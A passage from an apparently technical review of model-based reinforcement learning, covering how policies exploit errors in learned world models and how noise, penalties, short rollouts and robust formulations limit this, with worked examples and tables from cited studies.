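| Peg, 10 | 0.342 | 0.254 | 2.23 | 1.43 |

Noise consistently improved predictions in the peg task, although ten steps ahead both models were worse than one that ignores the changed action. In the pushing task, noise improved predictions three to five steps ahead but made them worse at one, two and ten steps.

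Gaggar and colleagues trained no policies in these models, so their evidence about exploitation is indirect. Better predictions of small deviations should make it harder for a policy to exploit model errors just outside the expert's behaviour. But noisy expert runs still leave much of the workspace unrecorded, and a policy could exploit errors there.

### Why a more accurate model can be easier to exploit

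In the pushing task at ten steps, the model trained on noisy runs predicted the state more accurately than the other model but predicted the effect of a changed action less accurately. This can happen because state error measures how far a prediction is from the truth, whereas choosing an action depends on the difference between two predictions.

Suppose a robot arm moves forward 10 cm at every step, and its action moves it 1 cm to the left or right. One model reverses left and right but is otherwise correct, so its predictions are off by 2 cm. Another gets the sideways movement right but overestimates the forward movement by 3 cm. If the goal is to move left, a program that uses the first model always chooses the wrong action, even though that model's error is smaller. The second model's error is the same for both actions, so it cancels out when the program compares them.

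A low average error also gives little information about states that are rare in the test data, and an optimiser may steer the policy towards those states. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. They add that a model can keep all the information needed to predict rewards and still lose a fact that matters for choosing a safe action. Regularisation that lowers the error on held-out recordings may still leave the exploit that yields the most reward.

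### Smoothing the value function

*Spectral normalisation* limits how steeply a value network's output can change. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix's *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. When a spectral norm exceeds a limit $\beta$ during training, the program reduces it to $\beta$. If the network has three layers and its activation functions do not stretch their inputs, its slope is at most $\beta^3$, so a limit of 10 allows slopes up to 1,000.

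*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* compares spectral normalisation with the penalty on worst-case nearby states that let a single model match an ensemble on Humanoid. On Walker, spectral normalisation reduced the distortion from model errors as much as the penalty did only when $\beta$ was as low as 10. At that setting the policy performed much worse, probably because such a smooth network could not represent real differences in value.

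The penalty is less restrictive because it acts only near states in the training data. It also takes little compute, since the program approximates the worst nearby state with a single step in the direction that changes the value fastest. Training on Ant took 48 hours with the penalty, 57 with spectral normalisation and 62 with an ensemble.

Like noise, both methods flatten narrow false peaks but miss broad errors, because a value function can be smooth and still far too high. They also need a value network, which Ha and Schmidhuber's method does not have. If a single regularised model replaces an ensemble, the program can no longer use disagreement between networks to recognise unfamiliar states.

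### Short rollouts

A model can be useful for a few steps even if its long rollouts are unreliable. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) built MBPO around this idea in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO starts from a real recorded state, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps, stores the result, and trains the policy and the value network on these short rollouts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes practical versions that mix in real transitions to limit the model's bias, often with 5 to 20 simulated transitions for each real one.

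Janner and colleagues first derived a guarantee of steady improvement for MBPO, but it was so cautious that real data always looked preferable to simulated data. The analysis supported short rollouts only after they added a measured estimate of how well the model generalises to new policies.

When each rollout starts from a recorded real state and lasts five steps, a policy can't complete a 20-step exploit within a single rollout. It can still use an exploit that earns reward within five steps.

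Short rollouts also depend more on the value network. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the program estimates the return as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat{r}_{j} + \gamma^{H}\,Q(s_H, a_H),$$

where $Q$ is the value network's estimate of everything after the rollout. Suppose $Q$ is 100 points too high and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The error adds 95 points to the estimate after a five-step rollout, but only 13 after a 200-step rollout.

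Ni and colleagues found that this effect can outweigh the danger of long rollouts. Their usual cutoff for disagreement between networks let many rollouts run for 64 to 512 steps in most tasks. When they lowered the cutoff to the 90th percentile of the disagreement in the recorded data, their average score on the 12 D4RL walking and running data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value estimates rose far above the returns the policies achieved. These experiments did not use an uncertainty penalty, which normally keeps value estimates down. So short rollouts reduce exploitation of the model, but they may need another safeguard against errors in the value network.

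*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO in a similar spirit, adapting its rollouts to where the model seems reliable.

### A shorter planning horizon

When rollouts are short, the value network still accounts for later rewards. A *shorter planning horizon*, by contrast, reduces the weight of those rewards, usually through a lower discount factor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that planning with a lower discount factor than the task's own can produce a better policy when data are limited. They interpret this as regularisation, since fewer policies can be optimal when distant rewards count for little, which makes overfitting to chance patterns in the data less likely.

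Lowering the discount factor reduces the value of distant false rewards, but it reduces genuine rewards at the same distance just as much. A false reward of 1,000 points that is 50 steps away adds about 605 points to a plan's value at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 5 at 0.9. An exploit that yields its reward immediately keeps its full value. The right horizon therefore depends on the model's accuracy, as the safe horizon did.

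### Penalising unfamiliar states

MOPO, the method that Ball and colleagues built on, charges the policy for entering states where the model seems unreliable. It trains the policy on the reward

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *MOPO* (2020) includes a performance guarantee that holds if $u$ is large enough wherever the model is wrong.

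The argument takes only a few steps. Let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be a policy's return in the model, $J(\pi)$ its real return and $U(\pi)$ its total uncertainty along the way. Suppose the model misjudges every policy by at most $\lambda U(\pi)$. The penalised return $\hat{J}(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi)$ is then never higher than the real return, and at most $2\lambda U(\pi)$ below it. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy with the highest penalised return, it follows that

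$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

If some policy really earns 900 points and its total penalty is 50, the chosen policy earns at least 800. Model errors can no longer inflate a disastrous policy's score enough for it to be chosen. But if the best policy involves a lot of uncertainty, the guarantee is weak, and the program may reject that policy.

The guarantee depends on $u$, which nobody can check where there are no data. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO experiments used only one estimate, the largest aleatoric uncertainty predicted by any network in the ensemble. This is a network's fitted spread, which can take arbitrary values far from the data. Later researchers tried other estimates, such as disagreement between the networks' predictions.

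A strong penalty can also reduce performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match the expert even when the recordings include expert behaviour, although well-calibrated uncertainty and a suitable $\lambda$ should in theory prevent this.

### Terminal states, adversarial models and denoising

A large enough false reward can outweigh MOPO's penalty. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) prevents this by ending the rollout when the networks' predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold. The simulated agent then moves to a terminal state with a very low reward. This stops exploits that pass through states detected as unfamiliar, but it also blocks good behaviour that passes through them. Ni and colleagues also end rollouts at unfamiliar states, but they don't add a low reward, and the value network still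 estimates the rewards that would have followed.

RAMBO, published by Rigter and colleagues in 2022, needs no separate uncertainty estimate. It alternates between improving the policy and changing the model to lower the policy's return, while requiring the model to keep fitting the recordings. The policy therefore trains for a kind of worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat{T}\in\mathcal{U}}\; J_{\hat{T}}(\pi),$$

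where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of models that fit the recordings well enough. If a trick depends on a lucky prediction that the recordings don't support, the program can replace the prediction with an unfavourable one. Where the recordings themselves are misleading, the model has to keep the error. On the 12 walking and running data sets, Ni and colleagues list average scores of 68.9 for RAMBO and 70.3 for MOPO, so training the model adversarially had no clear advantage there.

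In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney and colleagues (2019) trained a network to remove random noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. The network changes familiar stretches very little but pulls unfamiliar ones towards the data, so the size of its correction shows how unusual a plan is. The planner searches for plans with a high predicted return that need little correction. The noise is used only to train the denoising network and doesn't alter the simulator's predictions. Like a penalty, this method misses exploits that consist entirely of ordinary-looking states and actions.

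### How penalties differ from noise

Noise added throughout a simulator lowers the score of good behaviour as well as exploits. In the earlier Take Cover example, noise lowered the score of a 20-step exploit from 2,100 frames to 431, but it also lowered the sound policy's score from 900 to 800. Suppose instead that the program subtracts 100 points at each step it flags as unfamiliar. If it flags all 20 steps of the exploit and none of the sound policy's, the exploit's score falls from 2,100 to 100 while the sound policy's stays at 900.

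If the program detects only 10 of the 20 steps, though, the exploit keeps 1,100 points and wins. Noise would still have disrupted it, because noise acts whether or not the program detects the danger. A program that flags every new action as dangerous makes the opposite mistake and rejects improvements along with exploits.

MOPO's original penalty and raising the temperature both depend on the fitted spread of the model's predictions, so neither does much about a false prediction that the model makes with great confidence. An ensemble can sometimes detect such an error if its networks confidently predict different outcomes, but not if they all make the same mistake.

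### When robustness and regularisation are the same problem

In a *robust* decision problem, the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of possible environments. This usually takes a lot of computation, because every step of planning includes a search for the worst environment. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that for certain sets the search is unnecessary, because a penalty in a single model gives exactly the same values.

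The simplest case has uncertain rewards. Let $r_s$ be the vector of estimated rewards for the actions in state $s$, and $\pi_s$ the vector of probabilities with which the policy chooses them. If the true rewards can differ from $r_s$ by any vector of length at most $\alpha$, the worst expected reward is

$$\min_{\|\rho\|\le\alpha}\langle r_s+\rho,\,\pi_s\rangle = \langle r_s,\pi_s\rangle - \alpha\|\pi_s\|.$$

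The minimum occurs when the error $\rho$ points directly opposite to $\pi_s$. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 10 and 9, and $\alpha = 5$. Always choosing the better action has a worst case of 5. Choosing each half the time has a worst case of about 5.96, because the error can't lower both rewards by the full 5 at once. The penalty therefore favours policies that spread their choices across actions.

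If transition probabilities are uncertain too, the full penalty in state $s$ is

$$\|\pi_s\|\left(\alpha_s^{r} + \gamma\,\alpha_s^{P}\,\|v\|\right),$$

where $\alpha_s^r$ and $\alpha_s^P$ are the sizes of the possible errors in rewards and transitions, and $v$ is the vector of values for all states. The term $\|v\|$ appears because a wrong transition does more damage when the values at stake are large. The Lipschitz result had a similar logic, except that there the damage depended on how steeply the values change.

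On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues calculated the worst-case value of a fixed policy with the penalty and with the repeated search, and got the same answer. The calculation took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and about 98 to 119 seconds with the search.

The method has strict limits. To make the calculation converge, $\alpha_s^P$ must be smaller than

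$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and a second condition can lower the limit further. For 25 states and a discount factor of 0.9, this gives about 0.022. For 10,000 states and a discount factor of 0.99, it gives about 0.0001. Errors that make a fireball vanish are far larger. The proof also covers only finite sets of states and actions, and it allows the worst error to occur in every state at once.

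The equivalence explains why regularisation can make a policy robust, but doesn't justify adding random noise to the simulator, because it concerns the worst case within a set, while training with noise maximises average return. RAMBO is much closer to the robust problem than raising the temperature. Ni and colleagues describe MOPO's penalty as a softer form of the same idea.

### Whether pessimism is necessary

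Penalties, terminal states and adversarial models are all forms of *pessimism*, since they treat unfamiliar parts of the environment as worse than the model predicts. Ni and colleagues tested whether pessimism helps by adding penalties of different strengths to their own method, which otherwise trains for the average over 100 networks. A penalty of strength 1 lowers the reward by one point in a state with average uncertainty. The table shows average scores, leaving out robot-hand and maze tasks on which the method scored zero.

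| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL data) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL data) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

No single penalty strength clearly improved the average in any group, and in the mazes even the weakest penalty sharply lowered scores. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned their other settings for it. There were also large gains on some data sets that don't show in the averages. Besides Hopper with medium-quality recordings, a penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper with random recordings and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Each of these gains needed a different penalty strength, which would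 be hard to choose without testing policies in the real environment.

The version without penalties still used uncertainty to decide when to end rollouts. The result therefore suggests that a program often doesn't need to assume the worst about unfamiliar states if it stops simulating when it reaches them, but it does not show that ignoring uncertainty is safe.

The best pessimistic methods still led on average, with 83.6 against 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks and 73.3 against 64.7 on the NeoRL ones. The quality and variety of the recordings made a large difference. Ni and colleagues' method was among the best on 5 of 7 data sets with medium-quality behaviour and moderately varied coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. With narrow recordings, much of what a policy might try lies outside the data, and the ensemble may not include a model that predicts it correctly.

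Pessimism is easier to justify on physical robots, where trying an unfamiliar action can make the robot fall. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) keeps a MOPO-style penalty for epistemic uncertainty when training policies for real robots from recorded data. Ni and colleagues suggest putting the penalty back where safety is critical, even though their policies are designed to learn by trying things out.

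## How much noise is too much

Too strong a penalty discourages a policy from trying anything new, and too much noise can have a similar effect. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the score in the real environment peaked at a temperature of 1.15 and was almost a third lower at 1.30. Roboticists had found a similar peak in a hand-built simulator more than twenty years earlier.

### No noise, measured noise and double noise

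Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They measured how much its sensors and motors varied, then ran their simulator with no noise, with Gaussian noise of the measured standard deviation, and with noise of twice that standard deviation. At each level, they used an evolutionary algorithm to produce small neural networks that controlled the simulated robot. One task was to cover ground without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive towards a lamp. Five runs for each task and noise level gave 30 controllers.

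Jakobi and colleagues then ran the controllers on the real robot. They scored each one by eye, out of ten, for how well it behaved in simulation and how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The table shows the averages.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
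| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level scored best in every column. Across both tasks, its match with reality averaged 7.9, compared with 5.9 without noise and 6.1 with double noise. Those gaps are about 3.0 and 2.6 standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance. The differences in quality are only about 1.5 standard errors. Both scores are subjective, and neither directly measures how well a controller did its task on the real robot.

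Without noise, one controller learned to circle the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. Real turns are never that exact, so on the robot it drifted off its path and hit objects on its "blind" side. Noise should prevent this kind of fragile exploit.

The double-noise simulator produced the opposite problem, a controller that needed the extra noise. It steered towards a lamp using one light sensor on each side of the robot, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, neither sensor received enough light to trigger its wheel. In simulation, the noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were not noisy enough for that, so the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Jakobi and colleagues gave the controller 7 for quality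 in simulation and 2 for its match with reality.

Ha and Schmidhuber expected that an agent that could survive a noisy dream would do well in the cleaner real game. The lamp-seeker is a counterexample, because the noise helped this controller. Husbands and Harvey had earlier suggested that noise beyond the measured level might blur a simulator's errors and so improve transfer. Jakobi and colleagues call their evidence for this idea inconclusive, and their double-noise controllers transferred less well than those trained at the measured level.

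They also noticed that heavy noise made selection less reliable. The algorithm scored each controller on only two trials, and in the double-noise simulator the same controller's score could vary widely from one pair of trials to the next.

### A case where heavy noise helped

Seth found in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* that heavy noise sped up evolution. He used the same type of robot, but with a simulated battery, so it had to return regularly to a charging area marked by black floor and a light. He compared a simulator that had almost no noise with one that had a lot, some of it redrawn during each trial and some drawn once per trial.

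Controllers evolved in the noisy simulator reached the maximum lifetime in fewer generations and worked on the real robot. Those from the nearly noiseless simulator lasted just as long in simulation but did not work on the real robot. They mostly drove straight and turned at walls, which happened to bring them back to the charger in a predictable room. Noise made that strategy unreliable, and the controllers that evolved with it used the light to navigate. When Seth removed the light, they circled as if looking for it.

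Seth tentatively suggests that noise smooths the landscape of possible controllers and removes some of the local peaks where evolution gets stuck. His result may also differ from Jakobi and colleagues' because he judged each controller on twelve trials instead of two, which reduces the effect of luck on the average score by a factor of about 2.4. But he compared only two noise levels, and the lower one had less noise than reality, so his experiment shows that heavy noise can be better than almost none, but not whether a moderate level would have been better still.

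### Stronger noise in learned simulators

Wellmer and Kwok varied the strength of noise in a learned simulator. They kept an ordinary world model of CarRacing unchanged and added Gaussian noise to its latent vector at every step while the controller trained. The table shows the controller's scores in the real game.

| Noise added at every step | CarRacing | CarRacing (fixed tile count) |
|---|---|---|
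| None | 388 ± 157 | 399 ± 135 |
| Variance 0.01 | 442 ± 171 | 455 ± 171 |
| Variance 1 | 180 ± 132 | 147 ± 121 |

The weak noise raised the score by 54 points, or 14%, which is 2.3 standard errors for these two controllers. Modest variation between training runs could explain the whole gain. The strong noise cut the score by more than half, a drop of about ten standard errors, so its harm is much better established than the weak noise's benefit.

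The size of the strong noise explains much of the damage. Its variance was 1, and V's training keeps each latent coordinate close to a standard Gaussian, which has the same variance, so the noise was roughly as large as all the normal variation between frames. The weak noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. A temperature of 1.15 adds more variance than the weak noise only to coordinates that M predicts with a standard deviation above about 0.26.

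Wellmer and Kwok also varied the dropout rate in their learned simulator, where each random mask switches off part of the network. The model's prediction error on new recordings rose steadily with the rate, but the controller's score in the real game also rose at first, peaking at a dropout rate between 10% and 20%. A less accurate simulator can therefore be better for training, up to a point. They suspect that beyond this point the masks change the task itself, and that the best rate depends heavily on the network and the game.

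### How noise hides the difference between good and bad policies

Training works by comparing policies, so it slows down when noise makes their scores more alike. For example, two Take Cover policies with constant death risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500 per step survive 1,000 and 500 steps on average if there is no time limit. If noise adds a further risk of 1 in 500 per step whatever the agent does, the averages fall to about 333 and 250. The better policy then survives only a third longer than the other, instead of twice as long.

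With a constant risk, survival times have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two policies' own risks and $c$ the risk from noise. The number of episodes needed to tell the policies apart with a given confidence is proportional to

$$\frac{(a+c)^2+(b+c)^2}{(b-a)^2}.$$

In units of 1 in 1,000, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The expression is 5 when $c = 0$ and 25 when $c = 2$, so comparing the policies takes five times as many episodes with the noise. For a gap of three standard errors, each policy needs 45 episodes without the noise and 225 with it. The number of simulated steps only about doubles, because the noisy episodes are shorter. But Ha and Schmidhuber's evolution strategy always ran 16 rollouts per candidate, and with that many the better policy gets the higher average about 97% of the time without the noise and about 79% of the time with it.

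Noise could also hinder training by making each policy's score more variable, as in Jakobi and colleagues' experiment, but this explains the Take Cover results less well than shrinking differences between policies. In the dream, the standard deviation of survival times fell from 690 frames at a temperature of 1.00 to 269 at 1.30, so the standard error of the average over 16 rollouts fell from about 172 frames to 67. If candidates had differed as much at 1.30 as at 1.00, they would have been easier to rank at 1.30. However, both standard deviations describe one finished controller, not the many candidates that the search compared.

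The spread at 1.30 is also too small for the risk of death to have been constant. With the 2,100-frame limit, a constant risk that gave the observed average of 732 frames would produce a standard deviation of about 620. Deaths in this dream came at more similar times, perhaps because danger built up over a rollout. The two-policy example shows how noise can hide differences, but it does not model this dream accurately.

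At a temperature of 1.30, the controller survived 753 frames in the real game, more than three times as long as a random player, so Ha and Schmidhuber overstate the problem when they say that too high a temperature makes the dream too difficult for the agent to learn anything. The controller may have learned less because the candidate controllers' scores were too close together. It may also have learned a policy that suited the noisy dream but not the real game.

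Ha and Schmidhuber do not report running the controller evolved at temperature 1.15 in the dream at 1.30, a test that would help to separate these explanations. If it survived longer than the 732 frames achieved by the controller evolved at 1.30, the search at 1.30 had missed a better policy. If it did worse, the noisier dream favoured a different way of playing.

### Training without noise for a noisy world

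Adding noise during training can hurt learning more than the added realism helps, even when the real environment is noisy. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compared agents trained in a noisy game with agents trained in the ordinary version, and tested both in the noisy one. They used 60 variations of simple games modelled on PacMan, Pong and Breakout, and averaged results over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. The noise changed the transition probabilities, which made some normally impossible moves possible.

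In many of these games, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy test than those trained with it. No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game. The agents trained with noise had therefore not found the best policy, because the noise had made learning less effective.

The advantage of training without noise depended on what the agents explored. When agents trained with and without noise tried much the same actions in the same states, those trained without it usually did as well or better. They did worse when the noisy game led to situations they had rarely met in training. Bono and colleagues mostly used agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and they leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning.

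In these tests the noise was part of the target environment, so practising with it could clearly help. Adding more noise to a learned simulator than the real game contains lacks that benefit, so it is worthwhile only if covering the model's errors outweighs the drawbacks of the extra noise.

### Caution, precision and changes to the task

Even with unlimited training, too much noise can make the wrong policy optimal. *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper on two-armed robots, reports that noise in the simulated positions made policies more conservative and kept them from learning very agile movements that depended on quirks of the simulator's physics. That caution was desirable, but at a higher noise level it would also rule out agile movements that work in reality.

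In the earlier cliff example, the agent loses 10 points for each unit of distance it keeps from the edge and 1,000 points for a fall. The best distance is 0.65 with a noise level of 0.2 in the simulator and about 2.7 with a noise level of 1. If the real noise is 0.1 and the real edge is 0.3 closer than in the model, the first policy loses about 7 points and the second about 27. The extra noise makes the agent lose more points while barely reducing its risk of a fall.

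Extreme noise removes the agent's caution. At a noise level of 40, the best policy in the simulator is to walk right along the edge, because the agent's actions have so little effect that stepping back no longer lowers the chance of a fall enough to be worthwhile. In reality, an agent following this policy falls at least half the time, even though it could easily have stayed safe.

Rewards that need precision disappear at much lower noise levels. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for placing a peg within 1 cm of a hole, and a safe alternative always earns 40. If position noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, aiming for the hole earns about 95 points on average. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, aiming for the hole earns about 38, so the optimiser chooses the safe alternative. If the real noise is 0.5 cm, the robot then earns 40 points when it could have averaged about 95.

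Noise can also change the task. If a fireball component has a weight of 5%, fireballs appear on average every 20 frames at a temperature of 1.00, but about every five frames at a temperature of 2. A policy might then learn to survive fireballs at a rate that never occurs in the real game. A mismatch in noise can hurt performance whether training or the test has more of it. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) found that navigation policies did worse when the noise in the test differed from the noise in training. For a policy trained without noise, adding noise to the robot's movements in the test reduced a score that combines success with path length from 0.84 to 0.56.

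### Choosing the level with real rollouts

The most direct method is to train a controller at each of several noise levels and test them all in the real environment. Distinguishing a controller that survives 868 frames on average from one that survives 1,092, by three standard errors, takes about 100 real rollouts of each. Testing five noise levels would therefore take about 500, which is easy in a video game but slow on a robot. Those rollouts could instead be used to retrain the model, which might remove some of the errors that the noise is meant to keep the controller from exploiting.

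Picking the highest of several scores also exaggerates the benefit. Suppose temperature made no difference, but real scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 150 frames. With one controller trained at each of five temperatures and each tested on 100 rollouts, the best score would exceed the true average by about 185 frames. That is most of the 224-frame gain that Ha and Schmidhuber found between temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15. To avoid this, an experimenter can use the first round only to choose the temperature, then train new controllers at that temperature and test them on new rollouts.

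### Matching the noise to the model's errors

Another approach needs only recordings that the model did not train on. For a model that predicts a single Gaussian, let $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ be its mean and standard deviation for recording $n$, and let $z_n$ be what actually happened. The temperature that makes the $N$ recorded outcomes most probable is

$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{z_n-\mu_n}{\sigma_n}\right)^2.$$

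If the model's spread is right, the errors average one standard deviation and $\tau^*$ is 1, but $\tau^*$ is above 1 if the model is overconfident, because the errors are then larger than its spread implies. There is no simple formula for a mixture such as M's, but an experimenter can try several temperatures and keep the one that gives the held-out recordings the highest probability.

A model that has overfitted its recordings usually predicts too narrow a spread, so a temperature of 1.15 might only correct that overconfidence. Wellmer and Kwok's ordinary Take Cover model had a loss of 0.89 on its training recordings and 0.91 on new ones, which suggests very little overfitting. On CarRacing with a fixed tile count, the loss rose from 2.36 on training recordings to 3.10 on new ones. The small gain from weak noise in CarRacing may therefore have come partly from making an overconfident model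 more realistic. This evidence is indirect, because the losses also cover the predicted reward and the end of the episode.

For a two-armed robot that assembles blocks, *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2023) set the noise in simulated observations to 1 cm because the real observations were about that noisy. The noise made training much slower but was critical for success on the real robot.

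The noise should match the structure of the errors as well as their size. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, showed that some groups of real sensors err together, whereas simulators usually drew a separate error for each sensor. Adding a shared error to the separate ones improved transfer. M's 64 latent coordinates raise the same issue, because the program draws each one independently. When errors persist over time, noise that matches them only at a single step builds up too slowly over a rollout. Comparing the spread of real and simulated rollouts after, say, 50 steps would reveal the difference.

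Recordings of random play also can't show how large the noise should be in states that only a skilled or exploiting policy reaches.

### Raising the noise gradually

Starting with little noise and adding more as the policy improves can reduce the harm to learning. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act under Noise* with language-model agents that serve simulated customers and call software tools. The noise consisted of vague or contradictory requests and of tool responses that failed, broke off early or contained false information.

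Their program runs each task 64 times, at first with all runs clean. When the success rate in noisy runs comes within about 5 percentage points of the rate in clean runs, the program makes the noise harder and applies it to more of the runs, up to half of them. It compares noisy runs only with each other when selecting which behaviour to reinforce, so an agent does not get a low rating just because its run was noisy.

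The table shows success rates, in per cent, for the smaller of their two models on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every run | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some runs, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Noise in some runs, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Putting noise in every run removed most of the benefit of training, even on the noisy test. Mixing clean and noisy runs made the largest difference. The rising schedule added only 1.5 points on the noisy test, and that gain could be due to chance.

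An experimenter could apply the same rule to a dream by raising the temperature only when the controller survives almost as long at the higher setting as at 1.00. The rule needs no real rollouts, but it only indicates how much noise the agent can handle. It could raise the temperature well past the level that is useful in reality, so the experimenter would also have to set an upper limit.

### Tuning without access to reality

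Scores from the simulator alone are a poor guide to the right noise level. In Take Cover, the virtual score fell at every increase in temperature, so picking the temperature with the highest score would have meant using 0.10, the lowest tested, where the controller did no better than random play in the real game. Picking the dropout rate with the lowest prediction error would have meant using no dropout, which also produced one of the worst controllers.

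Testing each controller in a second world model not used in its training would be more informative. A trick that depends on one network's accidental errors should fail in a network with different errors. If a controller trained at 1.15 did better in the second model than one trained at 1.00, that would be some evidence that the noise had removed such tricks. The test can't detect errors that both models share, for example because the recordings never showed a certain danger.

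Without such a test, the temperature that best fits held-out recordings is a reasonable default. Taken at face value, Ha and Schmidhuber's scores suggest that setting the temperature too high does more harm than setting it too low. The score fell by 224 frames when the temperature was 0.15 below the best value, and by 339 when it was 0.15 above.

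## Noise in discrete-latent and diffusion world models

Ha and Schmidhuber could raise the temperature because their model M predicted a mixture of Gaussians. Newer world models often predict discrete codes instead, or turn random noise into video. Researchers use noise in these models for three purposes that are easy to confuse: to choose between possible futures, to keep long rollouts stable, and to alter imagined rollouts deliberately.

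### Temperature with discrete latents

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced DreamerV2, an agent whose world model replaced the Gaussian latents of its predecessor with *categorical* variables. For each variable, the model gives every class a probability, and the program draws one class at random. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which kept this design and learned over 150 tasks with a single set of settings.

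Temperature changes the class probabilities in the same way that it changes the mixture weights in M. A categorical variable has no Gaussians to widen, so a higher temperature makes rare events more common without adding noise to every coordinate. An experiment with a discrete model could therefore isolate one of the two effects that Ha and Schmidhuber controlled with a single temperature parameter.

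Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 has no temperature setting and samples each latent from the unaltered predicted distribution. Its success is therefore evidence that policies can learn from simulated rollouts with the noise level the model learned, but it doesn't test whether adding more noise helps.

DreamerV3 limits exploitation in other ways. Its imagined rollouts last only 16 steps and start from recorded states. The agent also keeps playing the real game while the world model trains. If a policy exploits an error in the model, its failures in the real game are recorded, and the model can learn from them. M could not learn from the controller's failures because Ha and Schmidhuber collected all of its Take Cover data before they trained the controller.

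### The 1% mixture in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 adds a small amount of randomness. Each categorical distribution is 99% network output and 1% uniform, so no class has zero probability. Hafner and colleagues added the uniform part to prevent spikes in one of the training losses, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the encoder's. This divergence grows without limit as the predicted probability of something that happened approaches zero. With 32 classes, the uniform part gives every class a probability of at least 0.03%, which keeps the divergence for one variable below about 8.1.

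The mixture was meant to stabilise the model's training, but it also adds noise to imagined rollouts. Suppose the latent state has 32 variables with 32 classes each, and the network is completely certain about all of them. At each step, each variable still has a 0.97% chance of being sampled as a wrong class. At least one variable is sampled wrongly in 27% of steps, and a 16-step rollout contains about five such errors.

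These jumps don't make the dream noisier than the encoded real game, because the encoder's distributions contain the same 1%, so the policy encounters random jumps in real play too. But the effect of a jump can persist in the dream, which has no new images from the game to help correct the model's memory.

The mixture also softens confident errors much more than a temperature of 1.15 does. If the network gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million, the temperature raises this to about 6 in a million, while the uniform part raises it to about 313 in a million. Applying the same temperature to the mixed distribution would increase each variable's chance of a jump from 0.97% to 2.7%, and the number of jumps per rollout from 5 to 14. A temperature that suited M could therefore be much too high for this kind of model.

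Another detail of the training loss could make DreamerV3's dreams noisier than the recordings even without a higher temperature. When the KL divergence at a time step is below 1 nat, a unit of information, DreamerV3 stops using it to improve the prediction. Suppose everything in the next frame is predictable except a fireball, which appears 5% of the time. Training on frames with a fireball raises its predicted probability only until it reaches 37%, and training on frames without one lowers it only until it falls to 63%. This loss therefore doesn't correct any prediction between 37% and 63%, although the true rate is 5%. In a game with many unpredictable details, the divergence stays above 1 nat and the distortion disappears.

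### Random latents can still miss randomness

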